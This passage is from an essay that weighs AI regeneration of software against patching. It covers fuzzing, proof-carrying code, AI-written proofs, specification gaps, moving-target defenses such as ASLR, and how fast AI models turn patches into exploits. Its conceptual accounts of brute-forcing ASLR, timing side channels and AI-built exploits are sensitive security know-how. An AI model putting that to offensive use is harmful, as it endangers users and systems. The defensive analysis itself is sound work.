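Defenders of stable software object to replacing a whole component when a small repair would do, because a repair leaves most of the code unchanged and most of the evidence about it still applies. Few of them want to leave known vulnerabilities in place. Stenberg's project fixes curl constantly, and Kirsch expects AI to make changes more frequent.

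People can check small changes quickly, though such changes are not always safe, as CrowdStrike's data file and the NSA's patches show. If someone discovers an overflow in the company's image reader, an engineer can add the missing size check, and an auditor can examine it the same afternoon. If regenerating the reader is the only way to fix it, the company must either leave the vulnerability open while people examine the new version or install code that hardly anyone has checked.

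## The case for checking every version against a fixed specification

The delay in that last case arises because people have to read the new image reader before anyone can trust it. If a computer could decide within an hour whether the new version was acceptable, the company could fix the overflow that day and replace the code as often as it liked. The middle position relies on that possibility and allows code to change freely as long as every version passes the same fixed check.

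People who favor checking every version against a fixed specification share Fowler's view that code is expendable. They also accept Kirsch's demand for evidence about important software, but they want a machine to produce new evidence for each version. The strength of that evidence depends on the type of check. Tests try inputs that somebody chose, differential fuzzing tries millions of generated inputs, and a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow.

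### Tests

A test runs a program on an input and compares the result with an answer written beforehand. Bun's translated code passed every test in its suite before the team adopted it. Anthropic reports that nineteen regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) surfaced afterwards, and that the team has fixed them all. That is few for so large a program, but most projects have much weaker tests than Bun and would probably miss more regressions.

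Adding tests is slow because someone has to decide the right answer for each one. A team replacing existing code can also get answers from the old program. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, had hundreds of AI agents turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The agents had to pass eight checkpoints and three rounds of hostile review, and the final check compared the new program with the old one.

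### The old program as an answer key

Differential fuzzing automates that comparison. The fuzzer changes some bytes of a real GIF file and saves the changed file if the two programs produce different pixels from it or only one reports an error. A person or an AI agent can then find out why. Nobody needs to know in advance what the damaged file should look like.

Google used this method when it translated giflib. According to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report, the engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils asked Google's model Gemini to translate about 3,000 lines of C into Rust. They kept the names other programs use to call the library, so those programs could use the new version without changes.

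Most of the human work concerned memory. C programs use pointers, which are memory addresses, and a C programmer doesn't have to specify which part of the program should release memory, or when. Rust code must make both clear to the compiler. People had to correct Gemini's first drafts on these points, especially where C programs pass pointers to the Rust code.

The engineers then ran both programs on more than 30 million real GIF files and checked that the pixels matched bit for bit, while Gemini repaired the Rust code in repeated rounds. A six-day fuzzing run of 200 million attempts exposed two faults in the original C code. The C program mishandled a rare case when decompressing a picture, and an earlier patch to giflib had allowed it to write outside the memory set aside for the picture. Outside researchers later reported the second fault publicly, but by then Google was running the Rust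 version, which did not have it.

Google had run its image reader in a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions meant to contain the damage if a malicious picture took control of the reader. The switch to Rust also let Google remove the sandbox, which made the slowest requests faster.

The giflib case weakens the argument that stable software is better because a new version starts with no record of reliability. Google could run 30 million stored pictures through the new code, even though it could not rerun years of use. If those pictures were a fair sample, the earlier formula gives 95% confidence that the two programs would disagree on fewer than one ordinary picture in 10 million. A team could easily repeat this test for every version. The case also counts against small repairs, since a patch caused the more serious of the two faults.

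Versions of an image reader are unusually easy to compare, however, because the reader gives the same output for the same file and changes nothing else. A team can't charge a customer's card twice to see whether two versions of a payment module agree, so it has to connect the new one to a simulated bank. In 2016, GitHub published Scientist, a tool for live services that only look things up. It runs both versions on a real request, returns the old version's answer to the user, and records any disagreement.

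Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the difficulty in a large live service, the one customers and the company's own apps use to reach Claude. Traffic had grown roughly 1,800-fold since early 2024, and Rust needed much less processor time per request than Python. Claude wrote a first version of the main request path in about a week. Showing that it matched the old service was harder, because users often rely on quirks that no test covers. The company checked the new service against the old one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

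A difference between two versions may be a fault in the new one, a fault in the old one or an intended improvement, and comparing them doesn't show which. In an exercise on C code from the Linux kernel, the verification company Runtime Verification tagged and documented every place where its Rust version differed from the original, so that an auditor could review them. A team that regenerates its code monthly would have to maintain a similar list. It would also have to keep a runnable copy of the old program, which would then be part of the specification and could no longer be thrown away.

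Comparing the two programs won't reveal a fault they share, and fuzzing leaves most inputs untried. If a fault appears only when four particular bytes in a file have one exact value, a fuzzer guessing those bytes at random succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so 200 million attempts would have less than a 5% chance of finding it. Real fuzzers do better than random guessing, but they still miss many faults. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Although V8 had already been fuzzed for years, in six months the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and an AI system that reads code found 45, with an overlap of only 25%. Dedicated experiments put the potential overlap nearer 60%, which still leaves many faults that only one of the tools could find.

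### Code that arrives with a proof

A proof can cover inputs nobody has tried. A GIF file stores its width and height in two bytes each, so neither can exceed 65,535. Suppose the image reader needs one byte of memory per pixel and holds the total in a 32-bit number, whose largest value is 4,294,967,295. The biggest possible picture needs 65,535 × 65,535 = 4,294,836,225 bytes, which fits. This calculation proves that the total fits for every picture size, whereas testing each size would take more than four billion runs.

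Now suppose a regenerated version uses four bytes per pixel and keeps the 32-bit number. The largest picture needs about 17.2 billion bytes. The total wraps around to a smaller value, so the program sets aside too little memory and writes the surplus pixels past the end of it. Nobody can prove the new code is safe for every picture, so a checker that requires a proof will reject it. Ordinary tests might well miss the error, because few test collections contain pictures with more than a billion pixels.

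George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed this kind of checking in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. It has four steps:

1. Whoever will run the code publishes a policy, for example that a program may write only to memory set aside for it.
2. The producer supplies the code together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software reads the code and works out the exact mathematical statement that must hold if the code is to obey the policy.
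4. A small checker confirms that every line of the proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, and that the proof ends in the required statement. It then accepts or rejects the pair.

Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs to decide which network messages to pass on. Each proof took a few milliseconds to check and was checked only once. The filter could then run at full speed without further safety checks. If someone tampered with the code in transit, either the checker rejected it because the proof no longer matched, or the altered code still obeyed the safety policy.

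Requiring a proof that each version obeys the policy suits AI-written code because checking a proof is easier than finding one, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. The recipient doesn't have to trust the generator or understand its code. Even an attacker who controlled the generator could not get a version that broke the policy past the checker, but could still add anything the policy didn't forbid.

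Safety now depends entirely on the policy and the checker, and checkers have faults too. The Linux kernel accepts small programs called eBPF programs after its verifier has checked them. These programs don't come with proofs, so the verifier has to do the full analysis, and it has grown to more than 20,000 lines. In December 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had used Claude to find more than 100 flaws in the verifier. They also found a five-line Rust program that reads memory after releasing it, an error the compiler is supposed to prevent but had allowed for over seven years. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) explains that faults in Rust's standard library can also let code that follows all of Rust's rules misuse memory.

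These findings make Google's removal of the giflib sandbox debatable. Exploiting the compiler fault would normally require an attacker to write the Rust code, not just send a picture, so the immediate danger is probably small. But the sandbox would also have limited the damage from unknown faults, including any at the boundary with C, where the compiler can't check the pointers that C code passes to Rust.

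Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, which people use to write and check large proofs, handle this problem better. Both pass every finished proof through a kernel that applies a limited set of logical rules. Independent programmers have also written alternative checkers for Lean, so a wrong Lean proof would have to get past those as well as the kernel.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs may do with the machine. In the 2009 paper *seL4*, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that they had proved the kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct against a mathematical specification. The specification describes what the kernel does in response to every request, so the proof covers much more than freedom from overflows. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the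 startup code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled instructions, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took another 11, plus 9 for tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof exposed 144 faults in the C code, which had already been tested and used.

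Klein and colleagues also recorded what happened to the proof when they changed the kernel:

| Change | Work to verify it again |
|---|---|
| Small local changes that did not affect behavior | Low, roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| A new call combining several existing ones, written in a day | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts and new memory management, which took several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
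| A faster way to reply to requests, affecting under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last row shows that the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof work a change requires. The new reply mechanism broke an invariant, a fact that is supposed to hold whatever the kernel does, and hundreds of other steps in the proof relied on such facts. If the kernel were regenerated from its specification, anything proved about the specification itself would remain true, but the link between the specification and the C code would need a new proof. At 2009 prices, redoing that proof every month would have been too expensive.

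Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the C source code requires. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy (2009) estimated that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, roughly three quarters of them proof. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues (2011) spent six years of processor time testing CompCert with random programs. They found no case where its verified parts turned a correct program into a wrong one, while every other compiler they tried had such faults. Outside those parts, they found that CompCert's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number, so the compiler sometimes produced an instruction that did not exist.

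One part of CompCert already follows the middle position. A compiler must decide which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and good methods for this are complicated and hard to prove correct. Leroy's team used an unverified program to assign the slots and wrote a verified checker that tests each result. Developers can rewrite the unverified program without changing the proof. If a result is wrong, the check fails and CompCert produces no program.

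### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the cost of expert labor limited verification to a few small, valuable programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) details the method.

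The libraries already had fuzz tests, short programs that pass arbitrary bytes to a library and check for crashes. The researchers automatically converted each test into a mathematical statement, roughly that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. Claude then proved each statement for the compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, including some 600,000 lines for a library with 18,000 instructions.

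The 180 million lines of proof are too many for anyone to read, but nobody needs to read them if the checker is sound. The proof attempt also exposed hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files, and Claude prepared fixes for them. A proof attempt finds such faults because it gets stuck where the code is wrong.

Klein's team proved that the seL4 kernel does everything its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a library doesn't misuse memory. An image reader that returned a blank square for every file would pass. One proof goes further and shows that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published description. The other proofs also cover only instructions for RISC-V processors. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of processors, whose instructions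 would need their own proofs.

The division of labor is the most useful part for regeneration because even a small edit can invalidate a proof about compiled instructions, but the fuzz test stays the same, and an AI can try to prove the same statement about the next version. The 123 libraries were existing programs, so the project did not show how reliably this works over many successive versions. The researchers also had Claude write, in Rust, an interpreter for part of Python and applied the verification tool Verus to it, which is closer to producing code and proof together.

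The alternative to a fresh proof is to repair the old one, which makes sense when most of the code is unchanged. In 2023 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a program for this called PROVERS. Its tools are meant to reduce the work of repairing proofs after each change, and to help ordinary software engineers design systems that are easy to prove things about. Collins Aerospace leads one of the teams, which builds on seL4. Researchers were already studying AI-based repair that year. *Baldur* (First, Rabe, Ringer and Brun, 2023) gave a language model a failed proof with the error message and had it try again. Combined with an older tool, the system proved about 66% of the theorems in its test set, a figure that is mainly of historical interest after the results of October 2026.

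If AI can produce most proofs on demand, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny had Claude describe part of Anthropic's own software in mathematical form. A few short requests led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that somebody chose. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with that choice, but their reasoning is sound, and a very small program can demonstrate it.

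### An empty list is sorted

Suppose a company asks for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that no number in the result is larger than the one after it. Given 3, 1, 2, a good routine returns 1, 2, 3. But a routine that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A generator could submit this routine with a valid proof that it meets the specification, and the checker would correctly accept it.

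The company might add that the result must be as long as the input, but code that returns 0, 0, 0 for any three numbers would still pass. It should instead require every number to appear in the result exactly as often as in the input. Even then, the specification sets no limit on how long the routine takes. If the company sorts customer records by surname, the specification also allows customers called Smith to appear in a different order each time the list is sorted, which may matter to a program that reads the list in pages.

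Few people would accept an empty list in practice, since the first ordinary test would expose it. The danger is greater with properties that neither the specification nor an ordinary test covers, such as how long the program takes. For example, a service might compare an eight-letter access code with the correct one and stop at the first wrong letter. It accepts the right code and rejects all others, so it satisfies any specification that covers only results. But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion.

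Programmers prevent this by writing code that always compares every letter. A code generator might remove the extra comparisons as unnecessary to gain speed. A compiler might too, even a verified one like CompCert, whose original proof covered a program's results but not its timing. In *Formal verification of a constant-time preserving C compiler*, Barthe, Blazy, Grégoire and colleagues (2020) modified CompCert and proved that the new version preserves this protection. A proof can therefore cover timing, but only if the specification includes it.

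Memory safety also fails to rule out many kinds of error. OpenNET's *Уязвимости в Rust-библиотеках zip-rs и librsvg* (2026) describes a flaw with the highest possible severity score in zip-rs, a Rust library for reading compressed archives that has about 10 million downloads a week. A zip archive lists its files in a central directory and describes each one again beside its data. One function in the library relied on the directory and another on the separate descriptions. An attacker could therefore build an archive that appeared to a virus scanner to contain a harmless picture but unpacked to a malicious program. Neither function misused memory, but the library was missing a requirement that both find the same files.

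A project described on the security site Openwall (2026) confirmed 63 faults in Rust software by triggering each one, including two in Chromium's Rust code for processing images. Some of the faults were panics, in which a Rust program stops itself on detecting an error, so someone could shut down a service by sending it a picture. A proof would rule out such a panic only if the specification treats stopping as a failure.

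Even an adequate specification can describe the wrong program. Runtime Verification's exercise concerned a vulnerability in Linux's code for USB cameras. The code counted the records a camera sent, set aside memory for that number, and then read the records in. It skipped one kind of record when counting but stored it when reading, so the records could overrun the memory. Someone simplifying the code for a proof might give the reading step a large block of memory. The proof would then succeed because the overflow can't happen in the simplified program. To avoid this, Runtime Verification kept the counting step.

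### Saxe's objections

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argued in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that better AI will not remove these gaps. Some faults, such as buffer overflows, are wrong in any program, so an AI can find and fix them without knowing what the program is for. Others violate an organization's own rules. Saxe imagines a hospital database where only doctors who are US citizens may see patients' records, but the program also admits nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule appears nowhere in the code, analyzing the code will not reveal the mistake. The rule might not appear in any document either, and sometimes nobody has decided what it should be.

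The middle position can reasonably handle rules that people know but haven't written down, because writing a specification forces somebody to ask who may see the records. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as one of the main benefits of formal methods. Once the hospital has answered, every later version must obey the rule, whoever or whatever writes it. AI can help by listing the cases that a draft leaves open, such as access for nurse practitioners, but it can't decide them. A hospital with thousands of such rules will still overlook some.

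Saxe's second objection is that a proof depends on assumptions that may be false. He describes a program proven not to expose secrets or alter protected files when it runs safe input. A second program downloads data from trusted websites and passes it to the first. If an attacker has taken over one of those websites, the data may be unsafe, in which case the proof is still valid but its guarantee doesn't apply.

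Verifying both programs together would have caught the error in this example. The programmers would have to prove that the second program's data is safe before it could use the guarantee, and the proof would fail because a website on a trusted list can still supply unsafe data. They could then test each download before running it, if such a test exists, or add the assumption that trusted websites always supply safe data. Adding the assumption is a bad choice, but it would at least be in writing, where an auditor could challenge it.

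Checking every version against a fixed specification works only as far as the verification extends. Saxe points out that modern programs belong to systems spread across many organizations that don't share their code, so at some point every proof has to rest on an assumption about a machine that nobody involved can inspect. A team can protect itself by assuming as little as possible about data from outside. A GIF reader suits this approach well, partly because it can be verified without assuming anything about the files it reads. Verifying a hospital database, however, requires assuming that someone has correctly identified who is a doctor.

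Saxe also warns that nobody can tell when the last fault is gone. He recalls a comparison to fishing in a murky lake, where the fish may stop biting because none are left or because the angler needs a net. This is a strong objection to relying on fuzzing, since Claude found hundreds of faults in heavily fuzzed libraries. It is a weaker objection to proofs, which, as Saxe acknowledges, do settle the question for the properties they cover. His last point is that many attacks need no fault in the software, because the attacker persuades someone to hand over a password. That is true whether a team regenerates its software or leaves it alone.

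Auditors of stable code face unwritten rules and false assumptions too, and they may know no more about the hospital than an AI does. But if a programmer who understood the hospital once built the right rule into the database, the rule stays in force as long as the hospital keeps that code. Regeneration can lose the rule, as with the undocumented safeguard in Treude's example, and the check will not detect the loss.

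## Does changing the code stop attackers?

No specification covers everything, so some versions will ship with exploitable faults. Supporters of regeneration hope that the code will change before anyone has an exploit ready. Moving-target defense is based on the same idea. Researchers have studied this defense for more than twenty years, mostly by rearranging a program in memory rather than changing its source code.

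### Shuffling a program's memory

Suppose an attacker sends a picture that overflows a buffer in a program's image reader. The surplus bytes can overwrite the address from which the program will continue, so the attacker can make it jump anywhere in memory. A good target is the standard C library, which most programs load and which contains a function that runs any command passed to it. If the library is always at the same address, the attacker can find that function's address on their own computer and use it to attack every other copy of the program.

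Most operating systems use address space layout randomization (ASLR). Whenever a program starts, ASLR adds a random offset to the addresses of the program's libraries and other large parts. An attacker who jumps to the wrong address usually crashes the program instead of gaining control of it. PaX brought ASLR to Linux in 2000, and the other major operating systems adopted it later.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how long PaX would delay an attacker. On the 32-bit computers of the time, PaX chose among 65,536 possible offsets for the library. The team added a buffer overflow, modeled on one in an Oracle product, to the Apache web server. They then used it to make the server jump repeatedly to guessed addresses for a function that pauses a program. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and Apache immediately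 started another with the same offset. A correct guess left the connection hanging for 16 seconds. Once the team had located this function, they could calculate the address of every other function in the library. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

Brad, a contributor to the Dailydave security mailing list, objected that the result depended on Apache accepting 150 connections at once, which other server programs would not do. That is a good reason not to generalize from the 216 seconds, but the same attack on a slower server would take the same number of guesses over a longer time.

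### The key and the clock

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) sets out a general model of such contests. A defender runs a service with a vulnerability that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender transforms the program using a secret, randomly chosen key, which in ASLR is the offset. Ordinary users get the same answers with any key, but an exploit works only if the attacker built it for the right one.

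The attacker first probes the system by sending requests that reveal something about the key. They use what they learn to build an exploit and launch it, but the exploit needs a little time to take effect. If the defender changes the key before then, the attack fails and the attacker has to start probing again. Changing the key therefore helps only to the extent that it makes the attacker's earlier work useless.

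### Why change at most doubles the guessing

An attacker who guesses blindly has very little work to lose. Suppose there are *K* equally likely keys, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. If the key stays the same, the attacker can try each possibility once. The right key is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, so the average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + *K*) / *K* = (*K* + 1) / 2.

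If the defender changes the key after every guess, there is no point in crossing off wrong guesses, because the next key might be one of them. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/*K*. Let *E* be the average number of guesses needed. The attacker always makes one guess, and with probability 1 − 1/*K* is back at the start, so

*E* = 1 + (1 − 1/*K*)*E*, which gives *E* = *K*.

Continual change multiplies the average number of guesses an attacker needs by 2*K*/(*K* + 1), where *K* is the number of possible keys. This is always less than two, and changing the key more than once between guesses has no further effect. With 65,536 keys, the average rises from about 32,768 guesses to 65,536. At the speed of the attack on Apache, that many guesses would have taken about seven minutes instead of three and a half.

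Increasing the number of possible keys is much more effective than continual change. Each additional random bit doubles the number of keys, which slows a guesser about as much as continual change does. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 random bits available. At the speed of their attack, guessing a 40-bit key would take more than a century on average. However, *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) reported that 64-bit Linux used only 28 bits for the position of the libraries and 13 for the heap, where programs keep working data.

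### Learning the key piece by piece

Change helps far more when an attacker needs a long series of successful probes. One example involves instruction-set randomization, in which a computer stores a program's instructions scrambled and unscrambles them with a secret key just before running them. If an attacker inserts their own instructions, the unscrambling turns them into nonsense.

A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but researchers found ways to attack such keys in small pieces. If an attacker can test one byte at a time, a fixed key takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, because each byte has only 256 possible values. *Moving Target Defenses in the Helix Self-Regenerative Architecture* (Le Goues, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2013) puts the time per probe in one such attack at about 20 milliseconds, so the attacker would have the whole key within about 20 seconds.

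Now suppose the defender changes the key after every *m* probes. The attacker succeeds only if the searches for all four bytes take *m* probes or fewer in total. For the values of *m* below, the chance of that with any one key is *m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)(*m* − 3)/24, divided by 256⁴. At 20 milliseconds per probe, this gives:

| New key after | Attacker's chance with each key | Time to reach a 90% chance of success |
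|---|---|---|
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,095 | 84 minutes |
| 50 probes | 1 in 19,000 | 12 hours |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 4.5 days |
| 5 probes | 1 in 859 million | 6 years |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 25 years |

Changing the key every 100 probes delays the attacker by little more than an hour, but changing it every five probes delays them by years. These figures are for an attacker who sends one probe at a time. An attacker with 256 computers could try every value of a byte at once and find the key in four rounds, or about 80 milliseconds.

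Sometimes an attacker needs only one probe to trick a faulty program into revealing an address, from which they can calculate the offset and launch the exploit almost immediately. The defender would have to change the offset between the probe and the exploit, which is impractical for most services. Rearranging the program more thoroughly doesn't necessarily help. *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries* (Sadeghi, 2017) describes an attack that starts from one leaked address and defeats any scheme for shuffling code, however small the pieces.

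Evans and colleagues suggest combining defenses so that an attacker has to defeat them together. If an attacker must know 24 random bits of an address before testing one byte of the scrambling key, they have to guess 32 bits at once. But the combination adds no protection against an attacker who reuses the program's own instructions, because that attack doesn't involve the scrambling key.

### Helix

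Helix, the system that Le Goues and colleagues built, changed the key every 100 milliseconds, or about once every five probes. Programs ran 14% slower on average. Almost all of the slowdown came from the software that unscrambled the instructions, so changing the key so often added very little.

Helix also tried to repair the fault. When its sensors detected a failed attack, it used the attacker's input to help locate the vulnerability. A component called GenProg then made many slightly altered versions of the program, tested them, and altered the more successful ones further. It repeated this until it found a version that withstood the attack and still worked properly. The team repaired real programs for less than $8 per bug, using rented cloud computers.

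In Helix, changing the key left every original vulnerability in place. It slowed attackers down and forced them to send more failed probes, which made them easier to detect. Only repairs to the program removed faults. Le Goues and colleagues also point out that a petty attacker could trigger a repair and so ruin the vulnerability for someone with a more valuable target in mind.

A team that regenerates its code every month can do something similar, but only if it passes on what it learns from attacks. With Fowler's method, the team could add each attack to the evaluations that later versions must pass. Unless the team gives the generator information about last month's attack, the new version will be safe from it only by luck.

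### Replacing source code on a schedule

When a browser maker regenerates its image reader, the new code is like a new key, except that attackers can download the code and study it without sending any probes. Users are protected by the time an attacker needs to find a fault and build an exploit.

Suppose the maker releases a new version every 30 days, each version contains a new vulnerability, and an attacker needs 14 days to find it and build an exploit. If the first version comes out on day 0, the attacker has an exploit on day 14 that works until the second version replaces the first on day 30. The attacker has an exploit for the second version on day 44, so users are exposed for 16 days in every 30. In general, if a version lasts *L* days and the attacker needs *A* days, users are exposed for a fraction (*L* − *A*)/*L* of the time, or not at all if *A* is greater than *L*.

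Attackers often used to need weeks to exploit a vulnerability, even when a published patch showed them where to look. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) gives examples. The WannaCry worm spread in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the vulnerability it used. A public exploit for the Citrix Bleed vulnerability took about two weeks in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. A defender who replaced all their code every month would have stayed ahead of many of these attackers.

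Anthropic then had its model Claude Mythos Preview work backwards from recent patches to exploits. The model built eight working exploits from 18 patches for the Firefox browser, which The Decoder reports took about 12 hours in all. The first was ready within an hour of the patch appearing in Firefox's public source code, 18 days before users could install the corrected browser.

The model also received 21 patches for the innermost part of Windows, whose source code is secret. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the computer. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

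Anthropic was testing its own model, but academic researchers got results in the same direction with an older OpenAI model. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the patches for 100 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The agent triggered 56 of them, and each attempt, including the failures, took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. Triggering a vulnerability means crashing the system, so an attacker would still have to turn the crash into an exploit.

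If attackers could deal with every newly generated version as quickly as these models dealt with patches, frequent replacement would give much less protection:

| Time to build an exploit | Exposure with monthly replacement | With weekly replacement | With daily replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| 5.7 hours | 99% | 97% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

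These percentages probably understate the danger to a specific target, because a break-in can take seconds. An attacker who only needs to copy a customer database can do it with an exploit that will work for one more day as easily as with one that will work for twenty.

On the other hand, the rows for one hour and 5.7 hours are too pessimistic about finding new faults. An attacker can compare a patched program with the old version to find the few lines that matter. When a maker replaces the whole program, almost every line differs, so comparing the versions no longer reveals the fault. This is an advantage of regeneration over patching, provided the maker doesn't describe the fault in its release notes.

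Attackers would then have to find the vulnerability themselves, which AI agents can also do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organizations' systems. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that this happened over days to weeks. If that is typical, replacing the code monthly is too slow to be reliable, but replacing it daily might still work.

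Daily replacement is hard to achieve on other people's computers. SecurityWeek cites Anthropic's estimate that Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of the devices an organization manages, and that those devices are typically forced to restart only on day 11. Many users would never run a version that was replaced after one day. A company that runs the component on its own servers could replace it daily more easily, since it can install a new version whenever one passes its tests.

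### Are real attackers getting faster?

The laboratory results do not yet clearly appear in records of actual attacks. Lbath and colleagues examined the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Among those that entered the catalogue within 90 days of public disclosure, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% entered on or before the day of disclosure, with no trend.

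Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to the first attack it observed fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025 it estimated −7 days, meaning that attacks typically began before there was a patch. AI can't explain the fall to 5 days, because it happened before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady delay in the catalogue. Defenders may be coping with the larger number of discoveries, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that such catalogues capture. Either way, the figures are discouraging for monthly regeneration. If an attacker has an exploit after five days, users of a version that lasts 30 days are exposed 83% of the time. But the catalogue covers only vulnerabilities that somebody attacked, so it gives little indication of how many others were too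 difficult to attack or not worth the trouble.

### Attacks that don't depend on the code

Some attacks work against every version. Suppose an online shop's specification lets customers view an order by entering its number but doesn't require that the order be their own. An attacker can enter other people's order numbers and read their addresses without knowing anything about the code. The same attack works after every regeneration that follows the specification without adding the missing check.

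Evans and colleagues use the term circumvention for attacks that avoid whatever the defender is changing. Their example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form and a poorly written program passes them to its database. Moving the program around in memory doesn't stop this. They also describe deputy attacks, in which an attacker gets the program to apply the secret key to the attacker's data. They conclude that changing the key gives no advantage against either kind of attack.

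That conclusion is too strong for regenerated source code, which can change more of what an attacker relies on than ASLR can. A new memory layout can't fix an SQL injection flaw, but newly written code might handle the form correctly. In 2011, Evans and colleagues concentrated on automatic changes to memory and instructions, partly because a moving target needs very many variants, and people had to write variants of a program's higher-level behavior by hand. AI has largely removed that obstacle. However, the new code may repeat the fault, and it cannot be expected to supply a rule that is missing from the specification.

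Hobson and colleagues propose three tests for a moving-target defense, each of which applies to regeneration:

- **Coverage:** everything the attack depends on has to change. Regeneration leaves the specification, the interface and usually the surrounding libraries as they were.
- **Unpredictability:** the attacker must be unable to guess the result of the change.
- **Timeliness:** the change has to come after the attacker has learned something and before they can use it.

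Having many possible versions of a program doesn't guarantee that attackers can't predict it. Hobson and colleagues examine a defense that randomly inserts do-nothing instructions into a program, which shifts the useful instructions that follow. A program of 1,000 instructions then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible variants. But the tenth instruction can move by at most ten places, so an attacker who needs only that instruction has few positions to try. Similarly, two AI-written image readers could differ in every line and still make the same mistake about the picture's height.

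### Many versions at once

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was a danger to security. When most computers run the same software, they have the same vulnerabilities, and one worm can spread through all of them. Biologists would call this a monoculture, like a country that plants a single variety of potato. The proposed remedy was for different people to run different systems at the same time, which didn't require any of those systems to keep changing.

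Giving each user different code forces an attacker to develop more exploits, while replacing the code regularly limits how long each exploit works. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same image reader, each exploit costs an attacker $2,000, and an exploit for one version doesn't work on any other. If every company installs the same new version each month, the attacker can attack all of them for $2 each but has to pay for a new exploit the next month. If each company has its own version and never replaces it, the attacker has to spend $2,000 on every company, but each exploit might work for years.

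Software variety protects the average company better than one that an attacker has singled out, such as a bank. Hobson and colleagues make this point about an app store that would give each user a different variant with every download. An attacker targeting one person would have until that person's next update to study and attack their variant.

Cheap exploits weaken the protection for everyone else. If AI reduced the cost of an exploit from $2,000 to $10, an attacker could build 1,000 separate ones for $10,000. A private version would still be harder to attack than a public one, because the attacker would have to get a copy or learn about it by sending probes. A worm would also spread more slowly if it had to build a new exploit for each computer.

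Evans and colleagues discuss N-variant systems, in which two or more variants of a program receive the same input and a monitor raises an alarm if they behave differently. If one variant uses only addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1, no single address can work in both. The defender doesn't have to keep anything secret, so guessing and probing don't help an attacker. But the variants must behave identically on harmless input, and regenerated programs may not, for example if the specification allows two different error messages. Running multiple variants also takes more computing power.

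### When change helps the attacker

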